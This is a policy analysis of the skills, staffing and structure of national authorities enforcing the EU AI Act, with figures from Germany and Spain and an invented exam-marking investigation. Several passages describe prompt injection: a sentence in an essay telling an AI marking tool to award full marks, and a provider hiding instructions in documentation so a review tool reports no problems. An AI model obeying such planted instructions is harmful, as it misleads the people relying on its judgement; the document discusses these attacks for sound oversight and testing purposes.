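Centralisation makes sense for general chatbots and large platforms, which work in much the same way everywhere, but less so for recruitment and education, where an investigator has to understand local CVs, school systems and labour law. The legislature left banking, justice and critical infrastructure with national authorities, and recital 31 gives specific sectoral supervision as a main reason for these exceptions. Few countries have a comparable AI supervisor for hiring or schools, which may explain why these uses are not among the exceptions, but investigating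 them takes just as much local knowledge. For recruitment and education systems, the AI Office should use its power to borrow national experts from the start.

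## Which skills do these tasks demand?

The Portuguese authority in the CV case needed people who could design a test with paired CVs, recognise indirect discrimination, and write an order that would hold up on appeal. The AI Act requires member states to keep such people available, but it describes them only by their fields of knowledge.

### What Articles 70(3) and 28(7) require

The main duty is in Article 70(3) (European Commission, *Article 70*, current text), which requires each member state to give its national competent authorities adequate money, equipment and people. The authorities must have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" with an "in-depth understanding" of AI technologies, data and data computing, cybersecurity, personal data protection, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. Staff must also know the existing standards and legal requirements.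 Member states must review these needs every year.

Notifying authorities have a parallel duty under Article 28(7), reprinted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 28 AI Act Notifying authorities*. They must have an adequate number of competent people "at their disposal", with the expertise their function requires in fields such as information technology, AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights. This wording is looser than Article 70(3)'s and seems to cover an expert borrowed from the accreditation body. But notifying authorities are also national competent authorities, so they must meet Article 70(3) too.

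Neither article defines "in-depth" by a qualification or a number of years' experience. The sensible reading of Article 70(3) is that the staff must cover the fields between them. Read literally, it requires each of these employees to understand every field in depth, which hardly anyone does. Under the sensible reading, an authority could comply by employing one expert per field, even if no two of them ever worked on the same case.

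"Sufficient" depends on the workload, which nobody will know until the high-risk rules apply. "Permanently available" is a more definite requirement. If an authority's only data scientist is away for 45 of the 260 working days in a year because of holidays, illness and training, about one serious incident in six will arrive while she is away, and the authority has only seven days to act on each. With two data scientists whose absences are unrelated, about one in 33 will arrive while both are away. The requirement also makes it hard to justify contracting out all technical expertise.

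In a June 2025 letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asked governments how they were meeting these duties. It asked specifically what expertise the notifying authorities had in information technology, AI and law. For market surveillance authorities, it requested only the general report on resources that Article 70(6) requires every two years. The letter did not define "adequate", so a government could count its staff and declare the number adequate. The next report is due by August 2027, four months before the requirements for recruitment software and other Annex III systems begin to apply.

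### From fields of knowledge to abilities

An authority can check these fields more easily if it turns each one into something a person can do.

Inspectors should have the data skills to tell when a provider's test results overstate a system's accuracy. Suppose a company reports 91% accuracy on 2,000 test images, and an inspector discovers that 600 of them were also in the training data and that the system got all 600 right. The system then made all 180 of its errors on the other 1,400 images, so its error rate on images it had never seen is almost 13%, not 9%.

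Understanding AI technologies includes reading evaluations critically. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, explain that a claim about robustness must specify the system or component, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the acceptable result. An inspector cannot test a provider's claim that its software "copes with poor image quality". She can test a claim that accuracy stays above 90% with a stated amount of noise, though a pass is little evidence of how the software handles blur or fog. Owotogbe and colleagues drew their requirements from 74 publications and put them to 128 practitioners, who strongly supported nearly all of them. The practitioners also added one that was missing from the literature, on external components and supply chains. Nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits.

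Designing a subgroup test takes knowledge of both statistics and fundamental rights. A statistician can work out how many cases each group needs, but may not know which groups the law protects or which disadvantages matter legally. A data protection specialist then has to keep the personal data used in the test to a minimum.

Authorities need cybersecurity skills to probe systems, for example by hiding instructions in a document or trying to make a chatbot reveal another customer's data. They also need these skills to protect the information they hold, which may include source code and trade secrets.

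Assessing risks to health and safety requires weighing one kind of error against another. For example, software that misses fewer tumours usually raises more false alarms, and a doctor can judge how many unnecessary biopsies one earlier diagnosis is worth.

An authority's knowledge of standards and law shows in its written decision. The authority has to support each finding with evidence and an article of the Act, and explain why a milder measure would not be enough. A good way to check the decision is to ask a colleague who did not work on the case to draft the company's appeal from the file.

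*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists business processes and corporate governance among the subjects an AI auditor should know. Article 70(3) does not mention either, but an investigator needs to understand both to find out who in a company approved a release and what that person had read beforehand.

### Which task needs which skill

The Act doesn't specify which skills each task requires, so the ratings below are a judgement based on what staff have to do. Reviewing a conformity file means checking the evidence behind a provider's declaration, usually after the system has gone on sale. The systemic risk column covers only the national authority's supporting role, such as asking the AI Office for information about a model or passing on an incident report.

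| Skill | Judging a certifier | Reviewing a conformity file | Investigating a system | Supporting a systemic risk case | Where the skill should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a case and writing decisions | Essential | Essential | Essential | Useful | In-house |
| Reading test reports and model evaluations critically | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | In-house |
| Auditing a data set | Useful | Essential | Essential | Useful | In-house |
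| Designing a subgroup test | Useful | Useful | Essential | Useful | In-house |
| Fundamental rights law | Essential | Essential | Essential | Useful | In-house |
| Data protection law | Useful | Useful | Essential | Useful | In-house |
| Standards and accreditation | Essential | Essential | Useful | Rarely needed | In-house |
| Protecting confidential material | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | In-house |
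| Attacking a system to find security flaws | Useful | Useful | Essential | Useful | Call in, with a security expert in-house to direct the work |
| Knowledge of the sector, such as radiology or schools | Essential | Essential | Essential | Useful | Call in, unless the authority already supervises the sector |
| Measuring a model's dangerous capabilities | Not needed | Not needed | Rarely needed | Left to the AI Office | AI Office and its contractors |

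An authority should keep in-house the skills it needs to make the decision, meet a short deadline or judge an outside expert's work. If a security firm reports that it found no flaws, someone at the authority has to ask which attacks it tried and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for audits of leading AI companies. Several organisations can share the work if none has all the necessary expertise, but one lead auditor must take responsibility for the whole audit, including its conclusions.

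A market surveillance authority that certifies police or immigration systems needs staff with the skills it would otherwise expect of a notified body, in addition to the skills in the table.

### What systemic risk work adds

The AI Office needs specialists whom national authorities mostly do not need. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes ten kinds of technology specialist. Some, such as software engineers and people who audit AI systems against legal requirements, would also suit a national authority. Others, including experts on AI chips, on forecasting, and on loss of control or biological weapons, would have little to do there.

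One specialised skill is elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists methods that the Code of Practice mentions, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools, different prompts or extra training. The evaluator also has to notice how a company counts success. If a model completes a task in 15% of independent attempts, it has a 56% chance of at least one success in five, so two correct reports on the same model could give different figures.

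Evaluating agents also requires practice reading very long logs of their actions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Its evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to analyse that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

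Checking the work of such agents is becoming a skill of its own. Suppose the agents mark 100,000 log entries as harmless, and an evaluator reads 300 of these, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. She can be 95% confident that the agents were wrong about fewer than 1% of the entries, but they could still have mislabeled almost 1,000.

Assessing biosecurity and cyber-offence risks requires experts in those fields. A language model can produce laboratory instructions that look convincing to a computer scientist but would not work, and a biologist is much more likely to notice the problem. A security researcher can tell whether a model found a new weakness or repeated one from a well-known exercise.

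The findings can be dangerous too, for example if they describe a working way around a model's safeguards. The team has to decide who may read the full findings, keep them on isolated computers and write a second version that explains the risk without revealing the method. EU Careers (2026) lists discretion and the ability to handle confidential information among the qualities the AI Office wants in its lawyers.

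These skills also determine how much an evaluator can do with access to a model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access, from querying the model with minimal background information to examining its internals with comprehensive information. They argue that more access helps evaluators miss fewer dangerous capabilities, but makes security and capacity harder to manage. An office with nobody who can interpret a model's internal activity would gain little from the highest level.

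National staff need to know when to refer a matter to the AI Office. Suppose an inspector is checking whether a chemistry tutoring chatbot tells pupils that it is an AI, and the chatbot gives her detailed instructions for making a toxic gas. She should secure the record, note the model and its version, limit who sees the text and contact the AI Office. She doesn't have to find out whether the instructions work.

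### Why the skills have to meet in one team

In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) examine the steps between a legal duty and a test result. They come from research institutions in Luxembourg and Bologna and from the AI Office. They write that an engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer reading Article 15 will think about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily check whether the other's work is adequate.

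MARLA stands for Map, Assess, Report, Learn, Adapt. A team first translates a legal requirement into tests or procedures, then carries them out and reports the results. The team draws lessons from the results, and the company, authority or legislature then changes its practice or rules. Buscemi and colleagues consider cooperation most important in the first step. For many properties, such as bias and robustness, there is no agreement on what result is good enough, so the team must also decide how it will judge the result.

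The researchers tried this with Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, whose chatbot Berry answers customers' questions. They and the bank began with seven categories of people whom the chatbot might treat differently, and expanded the list to eleven after working with the customer service team. The team also drafted more than 100 test questions in English, French and German, based on how customers use the chatbot.

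Thousands of test runs revealed no open discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filters refused some requests from members of certain communities as inappropriate while accepting similar requests from others. The researchers had not designed their test to find this. A team that counted only insulting answers would have missed it, even though a customer who can't get an answer about a loan is also worse off.

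In a second pilot, the researchers tested an Italian start-up's AI agent that helps companies write data protection assessments. They had no data protection expert for the tests, so they wrote the test cases themselves and had to assume which answers were right. This makes the accuracy results less reliable. If one in ten of those answers were wrong, a perfect system would score 90%, and a system that made the same mistakes as the researchers could score higher.

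The two pilots show two specific ways in which missing knowledge affects a result, and both could easily occur in an investigation. They do not prove that mixed teams reach better results. Buscemi and colleagues had no comparison group and say their cases illustrate the model without validating it. MARLA also does not explain how to turn a particular legal concept into a test, which is the hardest part.

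Other work on audits supports this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of how people audit AI systems, found that 44.8% of the documents it covered described a role for domain experts, who helped set expectations at the start or interpret results that called for judgement. One of the documents recommends that a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours together reading every case in which the AI failed. When the data scientist sees that the errors cluster, the radiologist can identify what the patients have in common.

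Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, expects authorities to find it difficult to "bolt together" technical, regulatory and fundamental rights expertise and apply it to complicated cases. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under supervision, require staff to do both.

Practice on a concrete case seems to help. In UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), two Swedish researchers describe a project in which transport authorities and companies studied the rules for smart ships. They met every month, but the work gained momentum only when they tried the authority's test guidelines on mock-ups. This exposed problems such as the lack of certificates for ships under five metres. The authorities were giving guidance, and the researchers stress that the companies had to trust them. An authority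 investigating a company can't count on that trust, so it has to bring more of the expertise itself.

### A team for an exam-marking case

In an invented case set in June 2029, a pupil in Austria narrowly fails a school-leaving essay that an AI tool marked. German is her second language, and her parents complain that the tool is unfair to pupils like her. The market surveillance authority assigns a lead investigator, a data scientist and an equality lawyer to investigate. It also calls in an expert on school examinations and a security tester.

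The data scientist starts with the tool's marks, which run from 0 to 100. Second-language pupils average 58 and other pupils average 64. If she were working alone, she might report a bias of six points.

The examination expert objects that the essay is meant to test how well pupils write German, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in their writing. He has two experienced examiners mark 400 essays from each group without seeing the tool's marks or knowing who wrote them. The examiners' marks average 60 for one group and 64 for the other, while the tool's average 58 and 64. The tool therefore accounts for only two points of the six-point gap, so the complaint begins to look minor.

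The equality lawyer points out that pupils are harmed mainly by failing, so the team should compare passes and fails:

| | Second-language pupils | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 400 | 400 |
| Essays the examiners passed | 300 | 340 |
| Of these, essays the tool failed | 32 (10.7%) | 10 (2.9%) |

The tool makes a second-language pupil whose essay deserves to pass more than three times as likely to fail, a difference of about 8 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 12). The lawyer had to raise her question while the team was planning the test, because she could not have answered it from a finished report on average marks.

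The lead investigator expects the provider to reply that human examiners disagree too, so he has the two examiners mark separately before they agree on a result, and records how often they differ on whether an essay should pass. The examiners differ on 3% of the essays in each group, so ordinary disagreement doesn't explain why the tool treats the groups differently. He also has the exam board replace the pupils' names with codes, so that the authority holds no more personal data than it needs.

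The provider offers to have people re-mark second-language pupils' essays that fall just below the pass mark. This might have settled the case, but the security tester has found a second fault. The tester raised a weak essay's mark from 35 to 80 by adding a sentence that told the tool to award full marks. Re-marking borderline fails would not catch this, so the authority orders the provider to correct both faults. The exam board returns to human marking in the meantime.

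If the data scientist spends 30 working days on each case like this and does no other work, she can handle about seven a year.

### Specialists or trained generalists?

Authorities with small budgets may prefer to train the inspectors they already have. The audit offices of Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom offer some support for this in their guide to auditing machine learning in public administration, which draws partly on pilot audits (Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*). According to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, the guide is meant for auditors with some knowledge of quantitative methods and doesn't assume expertise in machine learning. It comes with a catalogue of risks and tests, and a spreadsheet for working through them.

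Short courses have clearer limits. A training path at the European Court of Auditors includes eight hours on machine learning and two on auditing an AI system. That may be enough to ask a provider sensible questions, but hardly enough to design the exam-marking test. The European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities* describes a larger project in which UNESCO and the Dutch digital infrastructure authority trained more than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states. Of those who gave feedback, 97% said the training met their needs. This is encouraging, but it measures satisfaction rather than whether participants can find a fault in a system.

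The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has the most similar job, since it is the market surveillance authority for AI in the EU's own institutions and also certifies some of their biometric systems. It recruits both kinds of staff. The EDPS's *Expert in Market Surveillance of AI System* (2025) asks for two years of experience in market surveillance, good knowledge of the AI Act and excellent writing skills, but no programming. The expert handles complaints, takes part in investigations and drafts decisions.

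The EDPS's *Senior Data Scientist (Machine Learning)* (2025) calls for five years of hands-on experience and strong programming skills. Experience with tools for testing a system's resistance to attack is a strong advantage. Seven months later, the EDPS (2026) advertised for another senior data scientist with three years of hands-on experience with large language models. Few people could have had much more experience than that, because ChatGPT was little more than three years old at the time.

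These advertisements show what one regulator wants rather than what works. Still, the AI Office, which enforces the same Act, makes a similar division between technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, and also plans to put them together in case teams.

Generalists know how to run an investigation, and much of that knowledge will stay useful as the technology changes. They can also handle many cases without a data scientist, for example when a chatbot doesn't disclose that it is an AI or a provider has no risk file. But they are more likely to miss errors in a document that does exist. In the exam-marking case, a generalist with a checklist might have confirmed that the provider had tested for bias without noticing that it had compared only average marks.

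Most authorities would probably do best with a generalist to lead each case and a small permanent group of specialists, including at least two data scientists so that one is nearly always available. Generalists and specialists also need some training in each other's fields. Glerean's *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data* is one of the less common courses that teach data protection and ethics to cybersecurity professionals and developers.

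National authorities should choose sector experts according to which systems are in use. The EDPS asked EU institutions which potentially high-risk systems they had, and found most of them in employment and in the area of freedom, security and justice, which includes policing and border control. Its head, Wiewiórowski (2026), says in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* that the results helped it decide which technical capacity to build and where to put its resources. A member state could run a similar survey before its yearly review under Article 70(3) to learn which experts it needs, for example in school examinations, before it receives any complaints.

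## Do national authorities have these skills, and how can they get what they lack?

Few national authorities can yet have a team like the one in the exam-marking case, and several countries had not chosen their authorities by the summer of 2026. Under Article 70(6), member states had to send the Commission their first reports on the authorities' money and staff by August 2025. The Commission passes these reports to the AI Board, but the Act does not require anyone to publish them. The evidence therefore has to come from laws, budget papers and recruitment results, and those from Germany and Spain are detailed enough to show some of the gaps.

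### Which countries have named their authorities

At least 21 of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for designating both kinds of authority. By the Future of Life Institute's count of 17 June 2026, 18 had still not done so, and six of these (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither. Of the other nine, Italy, Slovenia and Finland designated theirs through laws that took effect only after the deadline.

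The number has risen since. Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), appeared on 28 July and made Germany at least the tenth country. Poland's lower house passed a similar law in June.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, one week before the deadline, 13 states had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. It gives three reasons for the delays. In France, ministries reportedly spent months settling which authority would get which powers. Luxembourg's government had sent its bill to parliament in good time, but parliament was still examining it. In Germany, an early election caused the delay.

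A country can also have named an authority and still be unable to handle a complaint. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark as complete because a 2025 law named the Agency for Digital Government as notifying authority and coordinating market surveillance authority. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (6 August 2026) reported that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had nowhere to complain. Both accounts may be right if the 2025 law does not cover the transparency rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2026.

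The Commission's public list of national contact points is also unreliable. In spring 2026, it had eight entries, three of them provisional, and it left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Institute counted as complete.

### The list of 2,000 authorities

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, counts about 2,000 authorities on a list the Commission published, plus 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. CMS concludes that the member states complied with their duty to name authorities, which is hard to reconcile with the figures above.

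Most of the difference arises because the list consists largely of authorities that already inspect ordinary products, in 38 categories such as tyre labels, tobacco and crystal glass. These authorities include the Greek recycling agency and the inspectorate for economic activities in Madeira. They may become responsible if AI turns up in a product they supervise, but being listed doesn't show that anyone there can test it. Several of the 38 categories aren't in Annex I, so some of these authorities may never deal with a high-risk system.

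CMS doubts that most authorities could interpret an AI system's source code. If each authority hired two data scientists, so that one was nearly always available, the EU would need 4,000 in total.

The database described in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) is a better guide to who will do the work. It lists 72 bodies with dedicated duties under the Act in 30 European countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. About two thirds of the countries spread the work over existing sectoral bodies, and just over a quarter concentrate it in one main authority. These categories are rough, since Cabas Arráiz counts the Netherlands as centralised although the Dutch draft law of April 2026 divides supervision among ten authorities.

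### Five countries

The table gives the position in June 2026, mainly from the Future of Life Institute, with Germany's July law added.

| Country | Legal basis | Market surveillance | Notifying authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Law of 22 July 2026 | Bundesnetzagentur, alongside product authorities, the financial supervisor and state bodies | Existing product authorities and the Bundesnetzagentur |
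| Spain | Decree of 2023 for AESIA; law on supervision still a draft | AESIA and sectoral authorities | Directorate-General for AI (proposed) |
| Italy | Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025 | National Cybersecurity Agency; financial supervisors for their sector | Agency for Digital Italy |
| France | Legislative proposal | Existing authorities, coordinated by the consumer protection directorate (proposed) | Existing authorities (proposed) |
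| Ireland | Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 | 15 existing bodies | Two ministers, the health products regulator and the communications regulator |

Each design determines which skills an authority starts with. Italy's cybersecurity agency presumably has people who can attack a system, but has had less reason to employ experts on recruitment or education. Ireland's 15 bodies know their sectors, and the government planned a National AI Office to coordinate them from August 2026. The office will be very important because a country of about five million people can't give each of 15 bodies a full technical team. France's coordinator knows how to investigate companies that mislead consumers, which is useful for the transparency rules but less so for testing medical software.

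### Germany's posts

The most detailed public estimate is in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the government's bill of March. It gives the expected work in minutes, and 96,000 minutes make up one full-time year. Converted on that basis, the Bundesnetzagentur's 43 posts divide as follows:

| Task | Full-time posts |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 17.8 |
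| Complaints | 5.8 |
| Tests of high-risk systems | 5.8 |
| Coordination and competence centre | 4.0 |
| Supervision in the regulatory sandbox | 3.3 |
| Other support for innovation | 1.9 |
| Contact point | 1.8 |
| Fines | 1.7 |
| Designating and monitoring certifiers | 1.0 |

The figure in the last row looks very low. Other authorities will designate certifiers in their own product sectors, and the Federal Office for Information Security plans to devote most of another post to this work. Even so, one official can't examine applicants for emotion recognition, speech analysis and AI agents with equal confidence, and has no colleague to ask.

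Market surveillance is better staffed, but its staff is still small. If six of those 17.8 posts went to data scientists, and every case took as much of their time as the exam-marking case, they could handle about 44 cases a year in a country of more than 80 million people.

Parliament added two posts. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the final need at 45 posts, of which 9.8 are for support such as personnel and IT. It estimates that the Bundesnetzagentur will need about €13 million a year, plus €7 million in one-off costs. The Federal Office for Information Security needs another 13 posts, the agency that develops technology for the security services needs eight, and the federal institute for occupational safety needs five.

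The 16 federal states bear €33.1 million of the €49.4 million that the law will cost public bodies each year. Their market surveillance of AI in products takes about 172 full-time posts. If the states divided these posts evenly among themselves and over ten product laws, each state would have about one person per law, and that person would be away when one in six incidents arrived. Senior-grade staff, who normally need a master's degree, account for only 14% of the states' working time, compared with 73% at the Bundesnetzagentur.

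These figures are all estimates of need. Most of the posts still depend on the annual budgets, and the German federal government admits that the authorities found the work hard to estimate because they had done nothing comparable before.

### Spain's recruits

Spain created AESIA in 2023 to supervise AI, but recruitment has been slow. AESIA advertised 19 permanent posts in March 2025. Its *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026) of 25 June lists the 35 people who passed, and on 1 July AESIA gave posts to 15 of them, leaving four posts empty after 15 months.

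For the general graduate posts, 31 people passed and eight were appointed. For the technical posts, in information technology, mathematics and AI innovation, only seven different people passed, one of them for mathematics. The four vacancies were therefore probably in specialised roles.

The selection method may have contributed to this. An exam counted for 60% of the final mark, and candidates who applied for several posts have the same exam mark on every list, so the future IT specialists apparently sat the same exam as the general graduates. An exam like that can show whether somebody knows the AI Act but is unlikely to show whether they would notice that test images had leaked into the training data.

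The agency is buying in some of what it lacks. The Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026) sets out commitments of €6.7 million for 2026 to 2028. Research agreements, mostly for university chairs in AI, account for €2.8 million, and commissioned administrative support for €2.25 million. The regulatory sandbox gets €1.5 million. (This is only part of AESIA's budget.)

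According to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026), AESIA has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, almost a year before it filled these posts.

### Why specialists are hard to hire

Pay is the obvious reason authorities struggle to recruit. The German bill puts the cost to the state of a senior official at €67.60 an hour, or about €108,000 for a full year, and the salary is only part of that. Leading AI companies pay experienced machine learning specialists several times the €108,000. Secure work and a public purpose attract some good people, but a 15-month recruitment process gives them time to accept another job.

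Authorities also compete with each other for specialists. The German government expects a shortage of AI specialists and argues that several supervisors in one country would compete for the same people. The AI Office and the notified bodies want to hire them too, so a notifying authority may have to assess a notified body that has just hired an applicant the authority wanted.

The need for security clearance further shrinks the pool of candidates. Under Article 78, when police, immigration or asylum authorities are the providers of a high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right clearance may see it. The Bundesnetzagentur also has to build a digital registry for classified documents. An authority may find a good data scientist and then wait months before she can see this documentation, or lose foreign candidates who can't get clearance.

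Finally, few sectoral bodies have enough AI cases to keep a specialist busy, and higher pay doesn't solve this problem. A data scientist who works on two AI cases a year and spends the rest of the time on ordinary product statistics will lose touch with the field and may well leave.

### EU laboratories and joint investigations

Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" but sets no deadline. These are laboratories that test AI systems at an authority's request, develop new test methods and give independent technical advice. They could hold equipment and test data that no small country would buy for itself, such as independent medical scans or a safe copy of a hospital's computer systems.

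The EU can help pay for the laboratories' work. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, they may work only for public bodies, so companies can't become their clients. The main difficulty is that an authority that relies on a laboratory for its hard cases has to wait its turn, and it has only seven days to act after a serious incident. The authority also needs someone who can write the request, because a laboratory asked whether an exam-marking tool is accurate will answer that question, even if the authority should have asked which students fail.

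Authorities can also investigate jointly, with each other or with the Commission, when a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in at least two countries. The AI Office helps coordinate these investigations. Czech, Portuguese and German inspectors, for example, could each test a CV tool sold across Europe with CVs in their own language, which would be hard for a single laboratory to do well.

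The main drawback is the time the authorities need to agree on a method, share confidential files and follow different national rules on inspections. If only one country has an experienced data scientist, that country will tend to decide what the team tests. Its partners should at least be able to repeat the analysis, because each has to defend its own order in its own courts.

### Shared experts and secondments

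A national pool uses scarce specialists much better than separate teams do. Suppose ten sectoral authorities each have two cases a year that need a data scientist for 30 working days. That is 600 days a year, or less than three people's work. A shared team of four could do it and still cope with illness and busy months. If each authority wanted two data scientists of its own, the country would need 20.

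Germany's coordination centre could become such a pool. Parliament strengthened its role in June, and the centre is to offer other authorities training and recommend tests. But the March bill gave it only four posts to support federal and state bodies. With so few people, it can answer questions and run courses but can't take part in many investigations.

Whoever manages a shared pool of experts decides whose case comes first. A school inspectorate with one complaint may lose out to a financial supervisor with a larger budget. Clear rules would help, such as a guaranteed number of days of expert time for each authority and priority for serious incidents.

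Secondments move people between institutions for a limited time. In September 2026, officials from Poland and Lithuania visited AESIA under an EU project on implementing the Act (Código Cero, *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania*, 2026). A visit like this is cheap and spreads practical knowledge, such as how to organise complaint handling, but it does not add specialists. AESIA's own new recruits had probably been in their jobs for only a few weeks at the time.

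A longer secondment gives the host authority a useful extra worker, but the home authority has to do without that person. This makes sense when the two authorities are busy at different times, or when the visitor comes back with a skill that nobody at home has. Secondments from AI companies are much riskier. An engineer who will return to her employer in a year has a reason to treat it leniently, and she may see its competitors' secrets. Universities are a better source, as long as the authority asks who funds the laboratory.

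### Outside contractors

The German federal government says that the coordination centre will need outside experts. Its staff often have broad knowledge but lack specialised AI skills, and the product laws in Annex I cover a wide and fast-moving field. The government expects this need to fall in the medium term as the staff learn.

A contractor is good value if an authority has few cases. At an assumed €1,200 a day, a 30-day case costs €36,000, so three cases cost about as much as a senior official for a year. An authority with one or two such cases a year saves money by using a contractor, but an authority with five should hire an official if it can find a suitable candidate.

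The people who are best at testing AI systems often advise the companies that sell them. A consultant may test a product for the authority in March and bid for work from its provider in June. The authority should require contractors to disclose their clients, and should bar contractors from working for the provider for some time after the test. It should also keep the test code and data. Otherwise, when the provider appeals, the authority will have to rehire the same firm at whatever price it asks.

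The Bundesnetzagentur is right to treat outside help as temporary, because an authority has to be able to judge its contractors' work. But governments have often planned to replace consultants and then not done so.

### Sandboxes as training grounds

A regulatory sandbox lets officials see systems while developers can still change them. The officials learn how a company chooses its data and which tests it skips when a deadline approaches, details they would struggle to learn from a finished file.

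How much authorities learn from a sandbox depends on its type. The German bill sets aside about €2.5 million a year for supervision in the sandbox, on the assumption that the Bundesnetzagentur will offer only regulatory guidance, without technical infrastructure or data. Giving guidance will be good practice for lawyers, but data scientists need systems they can run and try to break. The government plans to review the costs after the first phase, which runs to 2030, and could then add this kind of testing.

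Sandboxes create a subtler conflict of interest than contractors do. An official who has helped a company for a year will find it harder to conclude that its product is unlawful, since that would suggest her own advice was poor. The Act adds to this pressure by requiring market surveillance authorities and notified bodies to take the sandbox's exit report "positively into account". It also bars authorities from fining a participant for breaching the Act if it followed the agreed plan and guidance in good faith. An authority should therefore give any later investigation to people who did not work on that company's sandbox project, though this may be impossible in a team of three.

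### AI tools for document review

The German bill also calls for authorities to automate work with AI where this is economical and safe. Document review is an obvious candidate, because technical documentation is long and much of the first check is finding what is missing.

Suppose an authority has 1,000 files, of which 100 have a serious gap. A tool catches 90 of these and also flags 45 of the other 900 by mistake. Inspectors then read 135 files instead of 1,000, but they miss ten that have a serious gap. If they also read 100 unflagged files chosen at random, they have about a 71% chance of finding at least one of the ten and learning that the tool misses some serious gaps.

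Such a tool costs much less than a specialist. It works well for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a file contains test results for women over 60. It is less reliable at judging whether those results are good enough, and an inspector who has read only the summary would find it hard to notice a mistake.

Two risks are specific to this remedy. A provider could hide instructions in its documentation that tell the reviewing tool to report no problems. The tool may also run on a model from a company that the authority has to investigate, or from a competitor of the provider. The authority should keep confidential files on its own computers and be able to switch to another model without rebuilding the tool.

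### One authority or many?

The main argument for one central authority is that experts are scarce. If a country can find only five good data scientists, they will achieve more together than in five separate offices, where nobody checks their work or covers for them. A central authority can also develop one method for bias tests and use it for banks, schools and employers. Companies know which office to contact, as do people who want to complain.

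The association of German chambers of commerce, DIHK (2026), called Germany's supervisory structure partly opaque. In a statement published by the Bundestag, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, likewise asked the government to consider having one authority supervise all the banned AI practices. Parliament responded to the general concern with a committee of federal and state authorities and rules to help people find the right authority.

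The best argument for having many authorities rather than one is that AI is now part of what they already supervise. As CMS points out, nobody can supervise banks without looking at how banks use AI. A medical device inspector knows which errors harm patients, already has contacts in hospitals, and can examine the device and its software together. A central authority would have to acquire this knowledge for every sector or ask for it each time, and manufacturers would face two inspectors for one product. Specialists in one office may also focus on technically interesting systems and neglect dull ones that affect more people.

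The German government considered a single authority for all AI systems but rejected it mainly because it could not have set one up by the August 2025 deadline. This is a weak reason in hindsight, because Germany missed the deadline by almost a year anyway. The government's other argument, that separate structures would burden companies with duplicate supervision, is stronger.

The government chose an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur, rather than the data protection commissioner, to oversee sensitive uses such as policing, migration and the courts. It argued that data protection authorities lack experience of product regulation. The Weizenbaum-Institut points out that the commissioner is independent too. The commissioner would have needed product inspectors, while the Bundesnetzagentur needs people who understand fundamental rights. The commissioner's office gets 4.6 posts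 to cooperate with the Bundesnetzagentur.

Centralisation doesn't guarantee independence either. Under the March bill, the Bundesnetzagentur could act against a federal tax authority's AI system only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two did not agree by a deadline, the ministry would take over the case.

Very small countries have the least to gain from dividing the work among several authorities. Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the contact point. This keeps the few available specialists together, but the office may later have to investigate a product approved by a certifier it designated. Different staff should therefore oversee certifiers and investigate products.

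In larger countries, sectoral authorities can keep their cases and sign their own orders while a central team of specialists designs the tests, analyses the data and trains the inspectors. Germany has roughly this structure, but its central team is too small. Recruiting ten more data scientists for the coordination centre would be harder than paying for them. Their staff costs would be about €1.1 million a year, around 2% of what the German government expects the whole system to cost.
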